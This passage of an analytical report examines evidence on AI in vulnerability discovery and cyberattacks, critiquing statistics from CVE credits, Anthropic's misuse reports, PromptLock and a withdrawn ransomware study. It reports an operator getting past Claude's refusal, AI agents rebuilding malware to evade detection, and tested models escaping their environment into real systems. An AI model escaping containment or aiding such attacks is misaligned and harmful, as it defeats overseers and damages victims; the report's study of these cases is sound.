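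The scan is weak evidence about the model's limits, though, because it was run only once, with an unknown budget, while the later discoveries came from many people over several months. Fort, in a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, says that AISLE found six more vulnerabilities after curl had fixed what Mythos reported, and concludes that AISLE clearly did better on curl. But AISLE had been scanning curl since mid-2025, so if the six were in old code, its earlier scans had missed them too.

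In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. VulnCheck reported that, of the 34 published by then, curl had rejected 19, confirmed six and not yet assessed nine, and it cited this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's true positive rate. curl eventually accepted five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and another 36 were ordinary bugs. According to Stenberg, three of the remaining four were not bugs at all, and the last was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

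Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to a real problem. Stenberg judged the reports high quality but thought they far too often presented bugs as vulnerabilities. Curl had also begun setting a higher bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, so its 11% acceptance rate is not directly comparable with the 15–16% of the spring.

### Re-finding the showcased flaws

The flaws presented at the launch of Mythos Preview don't show that the model is special if cheap older models can find them too. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test of this that AISLE ran on the day of the launch. AISLE gave eight small models the FreeBSD function containing one of these flaws and some context about how data reached it. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Only one of the eight worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw, even though the prompt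 told them to consider sequence numbers wrapping around, which is the key to it.

A reader then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, three times each, and got false alarms in 12 of 18 runs. Three of the models raised a false alarm every time, so their success on the original code is little evidence that they can detect the flaw.

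False alarms matter much more in a real search. Suppose one function in 1,000 contains a flaw, and a model flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones. Only one of every 667 functions it flags will have a real flaw. Repaired code probably causes more false alarms than ordinary code because it closely resembles the vulnerable version, but even if the model flagged only 5% of sound functions, it would raise about 50 false alarms for each real flaw.

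Fort acknowledges that the models would do worse if they had to search a whole codebase, but argues that a well-designed system can narrow the search before it asks a model for a verdict. Two other security firms tested parts of that argument. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models either the whole file or only the relevant function, with eight runs for each combination. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* started with the whole file but had the model divide it into parts, then sent a separate agent to examine each part. Both firms tested Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that preceded Mythos Preview:

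| Test of Opus 4.6 | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, whole file | 0 of 8 as the main finding | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep, function only | Partly right in 8 of 8 | Fully right in 1 of 8, partly in 7 |
| Vidoc Security, file split by the model | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Pointing a model at the right code clearly makes the task easier. Across all five models, only 3 of Semgrep's 80 whole-file runs named the right function as the main finding, and none described the flaw completely. But the Vidoc Security result suggests that a model can do some of the searching itself, since nobody told it which of the FreeBSD file's 42 parts mattered.

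However, both firms had already chosen the right file. Anthropic also assigned each agent a file, but its agents had to search a whole project. Such a search seems affordable with older models too. Vidoc Security spent less than $30 per file, so 500 files would cost at most $15,000, close to what Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. But Vidoc didn't publish the number of false alarms, so we don't know how much checking the search would require.

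Older models may be able to find these flaws even though they failed in Semgrep's tests. A model that fails eight times out of eight could still have a success rate as high as 31% (the upper end of a 95% interval). By comparison, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times. The older models did fall short in Vidoc Security's tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, and neither it nor Opus 4.6 fully reproduced the flaws in FFmpeg or in wolfSSL, an encryption library.

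Carlini and colleagues concede to critics that Opus 4.6 had already found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked, but they write that it was much weaker at building exploits. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security did not ask their models to produce a working exploit, so their results don't show how well those models build exploits, which is where Mythos Preview's lead is clearest.

AISLE later ran a larger test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), of whether ten inexpensive models could find 95 published vulnerabilities that its own system had already found in eight projects. The models received the vulnerable files but no description of the flaws. Another model graded the reports without being told which model had written each one, and gave credit only if a report identified the right code path, cause, attack condition and impact. The best model found 65 of the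 95 in four passes.

A single pass found, on average, 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four passes, which is another reason not to conclude much from one scan of curl. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript projects but 31% of those in projects written in C, the language used for curl and most operating systems.

In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), Fort claims that AISLE finds bugs in well-secured code at a fraction of the cost of frontier models. HoF-Bench provides some support for this, as twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 of the 95 flaws for $66. That price doesn't include locating the right files or having people check the results. The models produced three to four separate findings for every known flaw they rediscovered, and nobody checked whether the others were real.

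All the authors have ties to AISLE, which they disclose, and they released their data so that others can check the scoring. The choice of flaws is a bigger problem for any comparison with Mythos Preview. AISLE's own system had already found every flaw in HoF-Bench, so the benchmark excludes any that only a stronger model could find. No frontier model was tested on it either.

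## Who is credited with finding a flaw

Curl's maintainers often know which reports involved AI because they deal directly with the people who send them. For software in general, the closest substitute is the credits in public vulnerability records. More than half of these records list no credits, and whether a record lists any depends largely on who published it.

### How a name reaches a CVE record

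A CVE record has an optional credits field. Each entry gives a name and may give a role, such as finder, reporter, analyst, coordinator or tool. The organisation that issues the record fills in the field. It may be the company that makes the software, a platform such as GitHub that hosts other people's code, or an independent issuer that publishes flaws for researchers. An AI system therefore appears there only if the person reporting the flaw mentions it and the issuer includes it.

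Syed (2026), in *Never Emitted*, checked all 4,889 records published during part of the summer of 2026 and found credits in 46.9% of them. (The paper describes the period both as two weeks and as 1 June to 14 August. Two weeks is more plausible, because issuers published about 9,000 records a month on average that year.) Of the 37 issuers with at least 20 records, 16 never filled in the field and 13 did so at least 95% of the time. These are some of the largest:

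| Issuer | Records | With credits |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 570 | 0% |
| VulnCheck | 473 | 92% |
| Microsoft | 438 | 0% |
| Linux kernel | 416 | 0% |
| WPScan | 342 | 100% |
| Patchstack | 207 | 100% |
| Red Hat | 143 | 57% |
| Wordfence | 121 | 100% |

GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel issued 29% of all the records and supplied no credits. WPScan, Patchstack and Wordfence, which specialise in the WordPress website software, issued 14% of the records but 29% of those with credits. Anyone who studies only credited records will therefore see too many website plugins and too few operating systems. They will also miss much of this year's growth, two-thirds of which Lbath and colleagues attribute to six issuers, including GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel.

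An empty credit field can mean that no outsider was involved, that the reporter declined credit, or that the issuer left the name out. Syed could tell these apart for GitHub, which displays credits on its advisory pages once the people named have accepted them. Syed collected 309 GitHub advisories that credited someone and had a CVE identifier, in six batches from June 2024 to August 2026. GitHub had issued the CVE records for 238 of them, and none of those records had credits, although all had other optional fields for severity and type of weakness. GitHub also exports its advisories as files in another standard format, and the 302 files that Syed retrieved had no credits either.

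GitHub had the names in all these cases, so we can't infer anything from an empty credit field in its records. Syed doesn't accuse the company of hiding credit. A GitHub employee wrote in 2023 that the company had postponed adding credits to the exported files because it would have made a project two to three times as much work. Syed has received credit in CVE records and so has a personal interest, but the data are public and the check is easy to repeat.

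Names can also disappear later. Many security tools use the US National Vulnerability Database instead of the original CVE records, and that database has no field for credits. Syed looked up 43 credited records there, and none of the entries included the credited name.

Some of the missing names are available elsewhere. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, collected acknowledgements from vendors' advisories, bounty programmes, open-source databases and the notes attached to code fixes. The credits field named a finder for 43.4% of records published from January 2024 to October 2026, and all the sources together named one for 73.0%.

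### How many records name an AI system

Lbath and colleagues found that 43% of records from 2026 name a finder of any kind. They counted a record as crediting AI if its credit, or a list published by an AI developer or security vendor, named an AI system or the organisation operating it. They found 2,290 such records in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 268 in 2025. These made up between 2.4% and 2.8% of all records in each quarter of 2026.

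They call this a lower bound because most records don't name any tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concludes that public data undercount AI discoveries. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives Google's reasons: CVE records have no standard tag for AI, and cloud providers often fix flaws in their own services without requesting an identifier. The bound isn't strict, since a flaw that an AI company's employee found by hand could also count, but such cases are probably few compared with unlabelled AI discoveries.

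If we ignore those false attributions, the true share follows from a simple ratio:

share found with AI = share credited to AI / chance that an AI find gets an AI credit

AI is credited with 2.6% of finds. Its true share would be about 5% if half of AI finds were credited to AI, and 26% if only one in ten were. Nobody has measured how often AI finds are credited to AI, so we can't tell from the records whether AI played a small or large part in this year's discoveries.

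The steady share within 2026 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Monthly CVE records almost quadrupled between January and October, so the number of records naming an AI system must have grown at a similar pace. AI's real share could still have risen if more of the growth came from issuers that never publish credits.

Some indirect evidence of unlabelled AI use exists. Lbath and colleagues found that people or teams with no previous credits received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. Newcomers who use AI without mentioning it would produce this pattern, but so would new bounty programmes or established researchers who change the name they use.

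### Counting Anthropic's finds

VulnCheck attributes 442 CVE records to Anthropic, out of 93,450 published by early November. Anthropic's own dashboard lists 230.

The two counts are compiled differently. VulnCheck searches CVE records, GitHub advisories, Linux kernel changes and Anthropic's ledger for anything it can attribute to Anthropic, and checks advisories by hand. The dashboard covers only open-source findings, and Anthropic may not learn of every identifier that a maintainer obtains. Searching only the credits field would produce a third count, because it would miss every flaw whose record came from GitHub or the Linux kernel.

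Neither count includes what Glasswing partners found in their own products. Those flaws are credited to the partner or, often, to nobody. Mosk found explicit evidence of internal discovery for only 4% of records. The figure rises to almost 15% if it includes flaws for which the vendor's own advisory credits nobody and Linux kernel fixes that name no reporter, both of which are probably internal finds.

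These missing finds could easily outnumber the 442. In Mosk's data, records affecting Microsoft products rose from about 100 a month before the Glasswing launch to 592 a month between June and September, and those affecting Google products rose from 70 to 671. Over those four months, the two companies had about 4,400 more records than at their earlier pace. Mosk attributes a third or more of the increase across all Glasswing firms to their own teams. A third of 4,400 is about 1,450, more than three times VulnCheck's total for Anthropic. Some of those finds must have come from other models or from people working without AI, but VulnCheck's 0.5% is a poor estimate of Mythos Preview's share of the year's vulnerabilities.

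### Reasons to mention AI, and reasons not to

A company that sells an AI scanner has a reason to name the product in the record of every flaw it finds. Lbath and colleagues report that the records naming an AI system come from only a few dozen organisations each quarter. We would expect this if companies with something to promote did most of the labelling, but it could also mean that few organisations are good at finding flaws with AI.

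Individual researchers also benefit from credit, but they may not benefit from sharing it with a model. Syed points out that for researchers who have no employer or university supporting them, a CVE record is often the only lasting evidence of their work.

Admitting to AI use can put a reporter at a disadvantage. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public, so a reporter who mentions the model may lose the usual period of secrecy. Google's open-source bounty programme and GitHub's both require proof with each report. This doesn't penalise AI use itself, but some reporters may expect closer scrutiny if they mention it. Maintainers who have received many worthless AI reports, as curl's did, may also be warier of a report that discloses AI use.

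Crediting AI doesn't seem to hurt a report everywhere, since Chrome fixed AI-credited reports faster than other outside reports. How often people conceal AI use is unknown.

### When a person and a model share the work

When a credit line names a researcher "using Claude", Mosk credits the researcher and records Claude as the researcher's tool. This is partly why only 14 of the 41,299 credited finders in Mosk's database are AI systems. Lbath and colleagues would classify a record with the same credit line as AI-credited.

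Neither rule shows how much the model did, though both are reasonable. The researcher may have found the flaw and asked Claude to explain one function, or Claude may have searched the whole project and written the report that the researcher forwarded. Lbath and colleagues describe a scale for such differences, from a system that only advises a person to one that chooses its own targets. A credit line rarely contains enough detail to place a find on that scale.

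Dividing the credit for a flaw between a researcher and a model doesn't help much in estimating the model's capability. When a record names several finders, Mosk gives each an equal fraction of the credit, which is a sensible way to measure researchers' output. But this method would always give a model working with one researcher half the credit, whatever the model had contributed. To estimate capability, we need to know whether the researcher could have found the flaw without the model, and how much time and money that would have taken. That requires comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it.

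### Are AI-found flaws more dangerous?

Google's report suggests that AI-found flaws are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. This is among the most useful things a flaw can offer an attacker. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that 50% of the flaws Google considered likely AI discoveries allowed it, compared with 26% of other flaws. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found one such flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were using it within four days of its disclosure. Google calls attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator and not yet an established trend.

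Google's risk ratings show a narrower difference. Google rated 39% of the likely AI discoveries as low risk and 58% as medium, compared with 69% low and 28% medium for the others. It rated about 3% of each group above medium, so the likely AI discoveries did not include a larger share of the most dangerous flaws.

Lbath and colleagues found no such gap in severity scores. Throughout 2026, records naming an AI system were about as likely to have a critical or high score as other records from the same issuers.

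The disagreement is probably mainly due to the choice of comparison group. Google compared AI discoveries with all other flaws, many of them in website plugins and small web applications. According to Markovic, Google thinks its result largely reflects research programmes' decisions to assign AI agents to infrastructure and other sensitive code. Comparing records from the same issuers removes much of this effect.

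An invented example shows that the choice of targets could produce Google's figures exactly. Suppose 60% of flaws in infrastructure software allow remote code execution and 20% of flaws in everything else do, no matter who finds them. If 75% of AI finds are in infrastructure, and 15% of other finds are, then:

AI finds: 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

Other finds: 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 20% = 26%

In this example, AI has no special talent for finding dangerous flaws. It only looks more often in places where dangerous flaws are common.

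The two studies also measured different things. A flaw can be severe without allowing remote code execution, like the one in Ghost that exposed the whole database. Even among flaws from the same issuers, AI discoveries could therefore allow remote code execution more often without being more severe overall.

Selective credit might also contribute, but it is probably not the main explanation. If companies advertise their AI mainly when it finds something dramatic, the flaws Google could identify as AI discoveries would be more severe than AI discoveries in general. But AI-credited records should then also look more severe than others from the same issuers, and Lbath and colleagues saw no sign of that.

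Unlabelled AI finds have the opposite effect, because they end up in the comparison group. If they make up a fraction c of that group and resemble the labelled ones, then

observed difference = (1 − c) × true difference

If c were 20%, Google's gap of 24 percentage points would correspond to a true gap of 30. The same dilution could hide a small difference in severity from Lbath and colleagues, but it could hide a large one only if AI had found most of the flaws in their comparison group. Google could test the explanation based on targets by repeating its comparison within each issuer and type of software.

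## What is known of attackers' use of AI

Unlike researchers, who usually want credit for the vulnerabilities they report, attackers want to stay hidden, so the public learns about their use of AI mainly from companies that caught some of them. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks had grown, citing AI companies' own security analyses.

### Who can see an AI-assisted attack

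| Observer | Usually sees | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Prompts, replies and the results of commands the model runs | Work done outside the model, use of other models, and often the outcome |
| Security firm | Its clients' networks and the malware it collects | Which AI tool the attacker used, if any, and everyone else's networks |
| Victim | Its own losses, once it notices them | The tool, the attacker, and any intrusion it never detects |

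How much of an attack an AI provider sees depends on how the attacker uses the model. If someone asks a chatbot for a script and runs it elsewhere, the provider sees the request but not the attack. If the attacker lets an AI agent run the commands, the results go back to the model so it can choose the next step, and the provider can follow the attack. Providers will therefore see more of the autonomous attacks than of those where AI only gave advice, even before they decide what to publish.

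Providers can also mistake an attacker for a customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers cases from the previous nine months, describes criminals who stole a company's access key to an AI model and used the model to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and no provider can then see how it is used. A skilled group that wants secrecy has good reason to do this, so providers may be missing some of the most capable attackers.

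Security firms find it hard to tell from inside a network whether a person, an ordinary script or a language model chose a command. Malicious software (malware) can contain clues, but 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. AI can also remove the quirks of language and coding style that help analysts identify an attacker.

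Malware occasionally contains proof that an attacker used AI, but this does not establish that the AI helped. The Russian group Fancy Bear used a program called LAMEHUG that contained ready-made prompts for a language model. CSIS reports that the security firm CrowdStrike examined the program and found no meaningful gain in effectiveness or sophistication.

Victims often know the least about attacks on them. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many companies don't run standard intrusion detection software. They expect AI to make these companies worth attacking by reducing the labour each attack needs. If Murphy and Stone are right, much of the growth in attacks will be at companies without standard software to detect them.

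### What a provider's banned accounts reveal

The largest collection of cases comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only some of the accounts it banned, chosen because there was enough detail to classify what the user had done.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They took this as a sign that AI was helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they acknowledged that better detection might explain part of the rise.

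We can calculate how much better detection would have to be to explain all of it. Odds are the share of higher-risk accounts divided by the share of low-risk ones, and

observed odds = true odds × (chance of including a higher-risk account / chance of including a low-risk one)

The observed odds rose from 0.50 to 1.28, a factor of about 2.5. If the true mix of users never changed, Anthropic must have become about 2.5 times better at catching and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That is a large change, but the company expanded its detection of cyber misuse after an espionage case in September 2025, around the start of the second period. This expansion probably explains some of the increase.

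Attempts to map the accounts on a network became 8.9% more common, while work on malware and other tools fell by 12%. This is consistent with attackers using Claude more during live operations, but the figures come from the same selected accounts.

Of the 832 users, 54 (6.5%) used the model to help with lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Attackers may seldom want AI for this, may use other tools, or may lose their accounts before they get that far. A provider that bans users early will see few attempts at later stages, even if its models are good at them.

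The scores don't measure successful attacks either. Guru and colleagues designed them to show which cases deserve attention, and a user who writes working malware can score highly without attacking anyone.

### The espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation by a group the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It said AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and called the operation the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without people.

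This report is more useful than most because it includes the number of targets, which is needed to calculate a success rate. If a handful means between three and six, the attackers got into 10 to 20% of their roughly 30 targets. Some journalists confused the organisations targeted with those breached. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* begins by stating that the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

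The 80 to 90% figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and published no formula. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes; in another, the ranges were two to six hours and five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, people did about 4 or 5% of the work by time, so the human share of 10 to 20% must measure something other than time spent on these steps.

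It also seems to leave out the software that connected Claude to hacking tools and passed work between its agents. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building this framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. Suppose AI did 85% of the tactical work, and building the framework took f times as much effort as all the tactical work together. Then

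AI's share of the whole operation = 0.85 / (1 + f)

If the two took equal effort, AI's share falls to about 43%. But the attackers could reuse the framework against hundreds of further targets, which would return the share towards 85%. A first attack takes much more effort than the next one, and anyone estimating future attacks needs to account for both.

People also approved each move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of which data to take. Klein said the work would have needed a team of about ten people without AI. That estimate describes the gain more clearly than a percentage does, but it is one company's guess.

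Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and so did Anthropic, which had used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence. The company does not explain how it confirmed the successful intrusions.

The main criticism of Anthropic's report was that outsiders could check very little of it. Reports of major attacks usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. SC Media also lists third-party confirmation and statements from government agencies among the usual evidence. Anthropic's report had no indicators. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations therefore couldn't use it to find out whether the same group had attacked them.

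Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were all standard and detectable with existing tools. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with companies and research labs. This answers part of the criticism, since the recipients can look for the attackers on their own networks. It doesn't help answer Easterly's question, because only Anthropic's logs show what Claude did. Beaumont is right about the standard techniques, and Anthropic wrote much the same, but this matters less than it seems to, because running ordinary tools against many organisations at once is a real capability even if the agent invents nothing.

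Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it strange that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, a closely watched American model, when they could run their own. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. They may instead have preferred Claude to their own models. Either way, other groups could be doing similar work on private models that no provider monitors.

Like the 30 supposed breaches, two other errors in accounts of the attack made the AI look more powerful. Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, and corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". At a US House of Representatives hearing in December, the congressman Josh Brecheen said the attack showed that complex campaigns could run with "little to no human interaction", which left out the human approvals.

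### The ransomware that came from a university

The security firm ESET (2025) announced on 27 August that it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware". Ransomware is malware that steals a victim's files or makes them unreadable so that the attacker can demand payment. This program, which ESET named PromptLock, used a freely available language model to write new code on each machine and decide which files to copy or encrypt.

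ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to examine. It had no known victims. A destructive function in the code was inactive, and the payment address reportedly belonged to the inventor of Bitcoin. ESET called the program a proof of concept in the same announcement, but said the threat was "very real".

Two days later, ESET learned that the program was a research prototype that a New York University team had uploaded during final testing, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET corrected its posts but maintained that it had found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, Md Raz, the project's lead author, said the coverage became widespread because the program was presented as "in the wild", meaning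 in use by real attackers.

ESET's claim is defensible if "case" means a program that exists, but not if it means an attack. People who count incidents later can easily confuse the two. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, says clearly that the prototype had caused no harm, but anyone who only totals the entries will count it along with real attacks.

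*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which modest open-weight models surveyed a computer and wrote both the harmful code and a personalised ransom note. The prototype ran under controlled conditions and did not include the steps needed to spread through a network, survive a restart or evade advanced defences. We therefore can't infer from this how often such a program would succeed against a defended company.

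PromptLock led people to overestimate how much AI ransomware was already in use, but it is also a reason to think they could miss actual attacks. Raz said that none of the major antivirus products had detected the file. The team needed only rented hardware and "a couple of GPUs", the chips that run AI models. A criminal who built the same thing and didn't upload it to VirusTotal could escape the notice of both AI providers and security firms.

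### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" attackers. Two of its four authors worked at MIT's business school and two at Safe Security, a security company.

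The paper lists eight gangs with their numbers of attacks, from LockBit with 815 to FunkSec with 74. These add up to exactly 2,272. So the authors had labelled eight gangs as AI users and then counted every attack by those gangs, without establishing what AI had done in any particular attack. In general,

share of attacks using AI = Σ n_g a_g / N

where n_g is the number of attacks by gang g, a_g is the share of those attacks that used AI, and N is the total. The 80% results from setting a_g to one for the eight gangs and to zero for all others. If the eight had used AI in a tenth of their attacks, the answer would be about 8%.

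The evidence for the labels was also weak. The source cited for Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, was a web page warning that the gang was "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the study period. The paper described WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, though both spread by ordinary automated means in 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

The evidence is better for two of the gangs. According to CSIS, FunkSec admitted that it had used AI to develop some of its code, and leaked chats showed members of Black Basta discussing ChatGPT as a way to write deceptive emails. The two gangs account for 8% or 9% of the attacks, depending on which of the paper's two totals for Black Basta is used. This evidence doesn't show that AI drove all of their attacks, since a gang might use a chatbot for a few emails and do everything else as before.

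Criticism spread that autumn, and MIT withdrew the paper. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Beaumont, who tracks many of these gangs, calling the paper "almost complete nonsense" because it gave no evidence that the gangs used AI. Siegel replied that the paper was being revised, and described its main points as the growing use of AI in ransomware, the need to measure that use, and steps companies could take to prepare.

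That claim is much smaller than the one in the title, and it may well be true. The withdrawal removed a bad estimate but did not supply a better one, so it does not show that AI played almost no part in ransomware. In January 2026 the MIT group and two partners won a €700,000 grant for a project to try to distinguish AI-driven threats from conventional ones. They will use malware collections that include VirusTotal, according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #62* (2026). They will need a way to exclude research prototypes such as PromptLock, which could otherwise end up in the new figures.

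A similar problem may affect CrowdStrike's report that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025. If the count includes every attack by a group once CrowdStrike has seen that group use AI, it can rise without any change in the attacks. Suppose two groups each carry out 100 attacks a year, and only one has ever used AI. If the other tries a chatbot once the next year, attacks by AI-enabled groups double from 100 to 200. Separately, CSIS says of the 89% rise that most of the attacks used familiar methods.

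### Better-documented cases from 2026

Anthropic's September report contains stronger evidence than the one from 2025. Its most detailed case concerns Russian-speaking hackers who spied on Ukrainian and other European governments and on makers of military drones. They targeted more than 20 organisations and took mail records from at least eight. In a separate intrusion, they stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

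AI did much of the routine work. It prepared websites and deceptive emails, sorted stolen data and checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware. If they had, agents rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise an attacker's tools, and rebuilding malware this way could make that time much shorter. Anthropic says attackers could outpace defenders this way "at least in theory", and gives no figures for how long each rebuild took.

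This time Anthropic named the malware and included indicators of compromise. It also cited public reporting that had linked the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group, and Microsoft's description in July of the same method of delivering malware through hotel internet access. Microsoft's account makes it more credible that the operation took place, but the evidence for how much of the work AI did still comes mainly from Anthropic's logs.

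Another set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of the provider's customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Some other details in these cases come from the criminals. For example, they said they could control electric car chargers in people's homes, which Anthropic reports only as a claim. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate what they can do, so a reader adding up the harms should leave such statements out until someone confirms them.

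CSIS considers a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more representative than the Chinese campaign. A single capable operator personally directed every stage, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to scout hundreds of servers and improve exploits faster. Claude refused to help at first, but the operator got around the refusal within 40 minutes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have seen all of the work from its own logs, because the operator used both companies' models.

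Microsoft has also seen North Korean hackers use language models to study published vulnerabilities and choose targets. This modest use of AI is probably common, but it leaves few traces and is not very newsworthy.

CSIS concluded after the launch of Mythos Preview that autonomous attacks were still largely aspirational. By September, Anthropic reported that AI had executed or coordinated most of the operations it described. Attackers may have advanced in those months, but Anthropic also states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. That selection would favour autonomous attacks even if most criminals still used older methods.

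None of the cyber cases involved Mythos Preview or its successors, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on those models. It credits their safeguards with greatly limiting harmful use. Restricted access must have helped too, and some misuse could have escaped detection. The cases therefore show what attackers achieved with weaker models, and we can't infer from them what the same people would do with Mythos Preview.

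### Why companies name attackers and tools

ESET, Anthropic and the NYU team all described their cases as a first of some kind, and all of them benefit from the attention a first attracts. ESET sells protection against malware. Anthropic's report on the Chinese campaign ends by advising security teams to use AI for defence, which is reasonable advice but also good for Anthropic's sales.

*A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) examined how commercial interests affect what gets published by comparing security companies' public reports with those of independent research centres. The companies concentrated on sophisticated threats to prominent victims and neglected attacks on civil society groups, which can't afford expensive protection. The companies' reports alone would therefore give a distorted picture of cyber conflict, even if every report was accurate.

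AI providers have a somewhat different bias, because their customers include the attackers but usually not the victims. Anthropic can notice an attack on a poor organisation as easily as one on a bank if the attacker uses Claude. Its September report, for example, covers surveillance of dissidents. But Anthropic still chooses which cases to write up, and a state espionage group will usually make a more interesting case than someone sending crude scam emails.

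Providers also have a reason not to report misuse, since reporting it means admitting that their safeguards failed. A company that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds will appear to have a more dangerous product than one that never looks and so has nothing to report. The number of known attacks using Claude is therefore poor evidence of whether attackers prefer it to other models.

A company that lost customer data may prefer to blame an advanced AI attack rather than an employee's weak password, or to say nothing. Governments name foreign attackers partly to deter them, but may withhold the evidence to protect their sources. The working hours that Klein mentioned as one sign of a Chinese operation, nine to six with weekends off, would also fit office workers in many other countries. Klein said there was other evidence that Anthropic couldn't share.

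Surveys of cybercrime losses are often unreliable too, and Florêncio and Herley explain why in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). A few people suffer most of the losses, and nobody checks the answers. In a survey of 1,000 people meant to represent 200 million, each person stands for 200,000 others. One respondent who wrongly reports a loss of $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Errors in the other direction can't cancel this out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

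Counts of AI attacks have the same weakness, because one attack can have many victims. The affiliate that reached 200 organisations through one software provider can be counted as one operation or as 200 victims. Another ShinyHunters case reached thousands. In a count of victims, wrongly attributing a single attack of that size to AI could outweigh hundreds of correctly classified small attacks.

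### When the attacker is a model under test

Some of the clearest evidence about complete attacks comes from models that were being tested rather than used by criminals. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and others in July 2026 escaped their test environment by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability, according to Lbath and colleagues. Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute also disclosed in 2026 that models they were testing had entered real systems.

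In these cases the developer or tester has a log of the whole attack and knows which model was running, what instructions it had and what the run cost. Nobody needs to use the speed of requests to infer how much of the work AI did. The organisation whose systems the model entered can also confirm the intrusion independently. In criminal cases, a full log and independent confirmation are almost never both available.

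The incidents show that models can break in unaided, but not how well they would do against a chosen target, because an agent that wanders out of a test may attack whatever is easiest to reach. To estimate how often this happens, we need to separate three things:

incidents per run = chance that a run can reach a real system × chance that the model then attacks × chance that the attack succeeds

Only the last one measures capability. The first depends on how well the tester isolated the model, and the second depends on how the model behaves.

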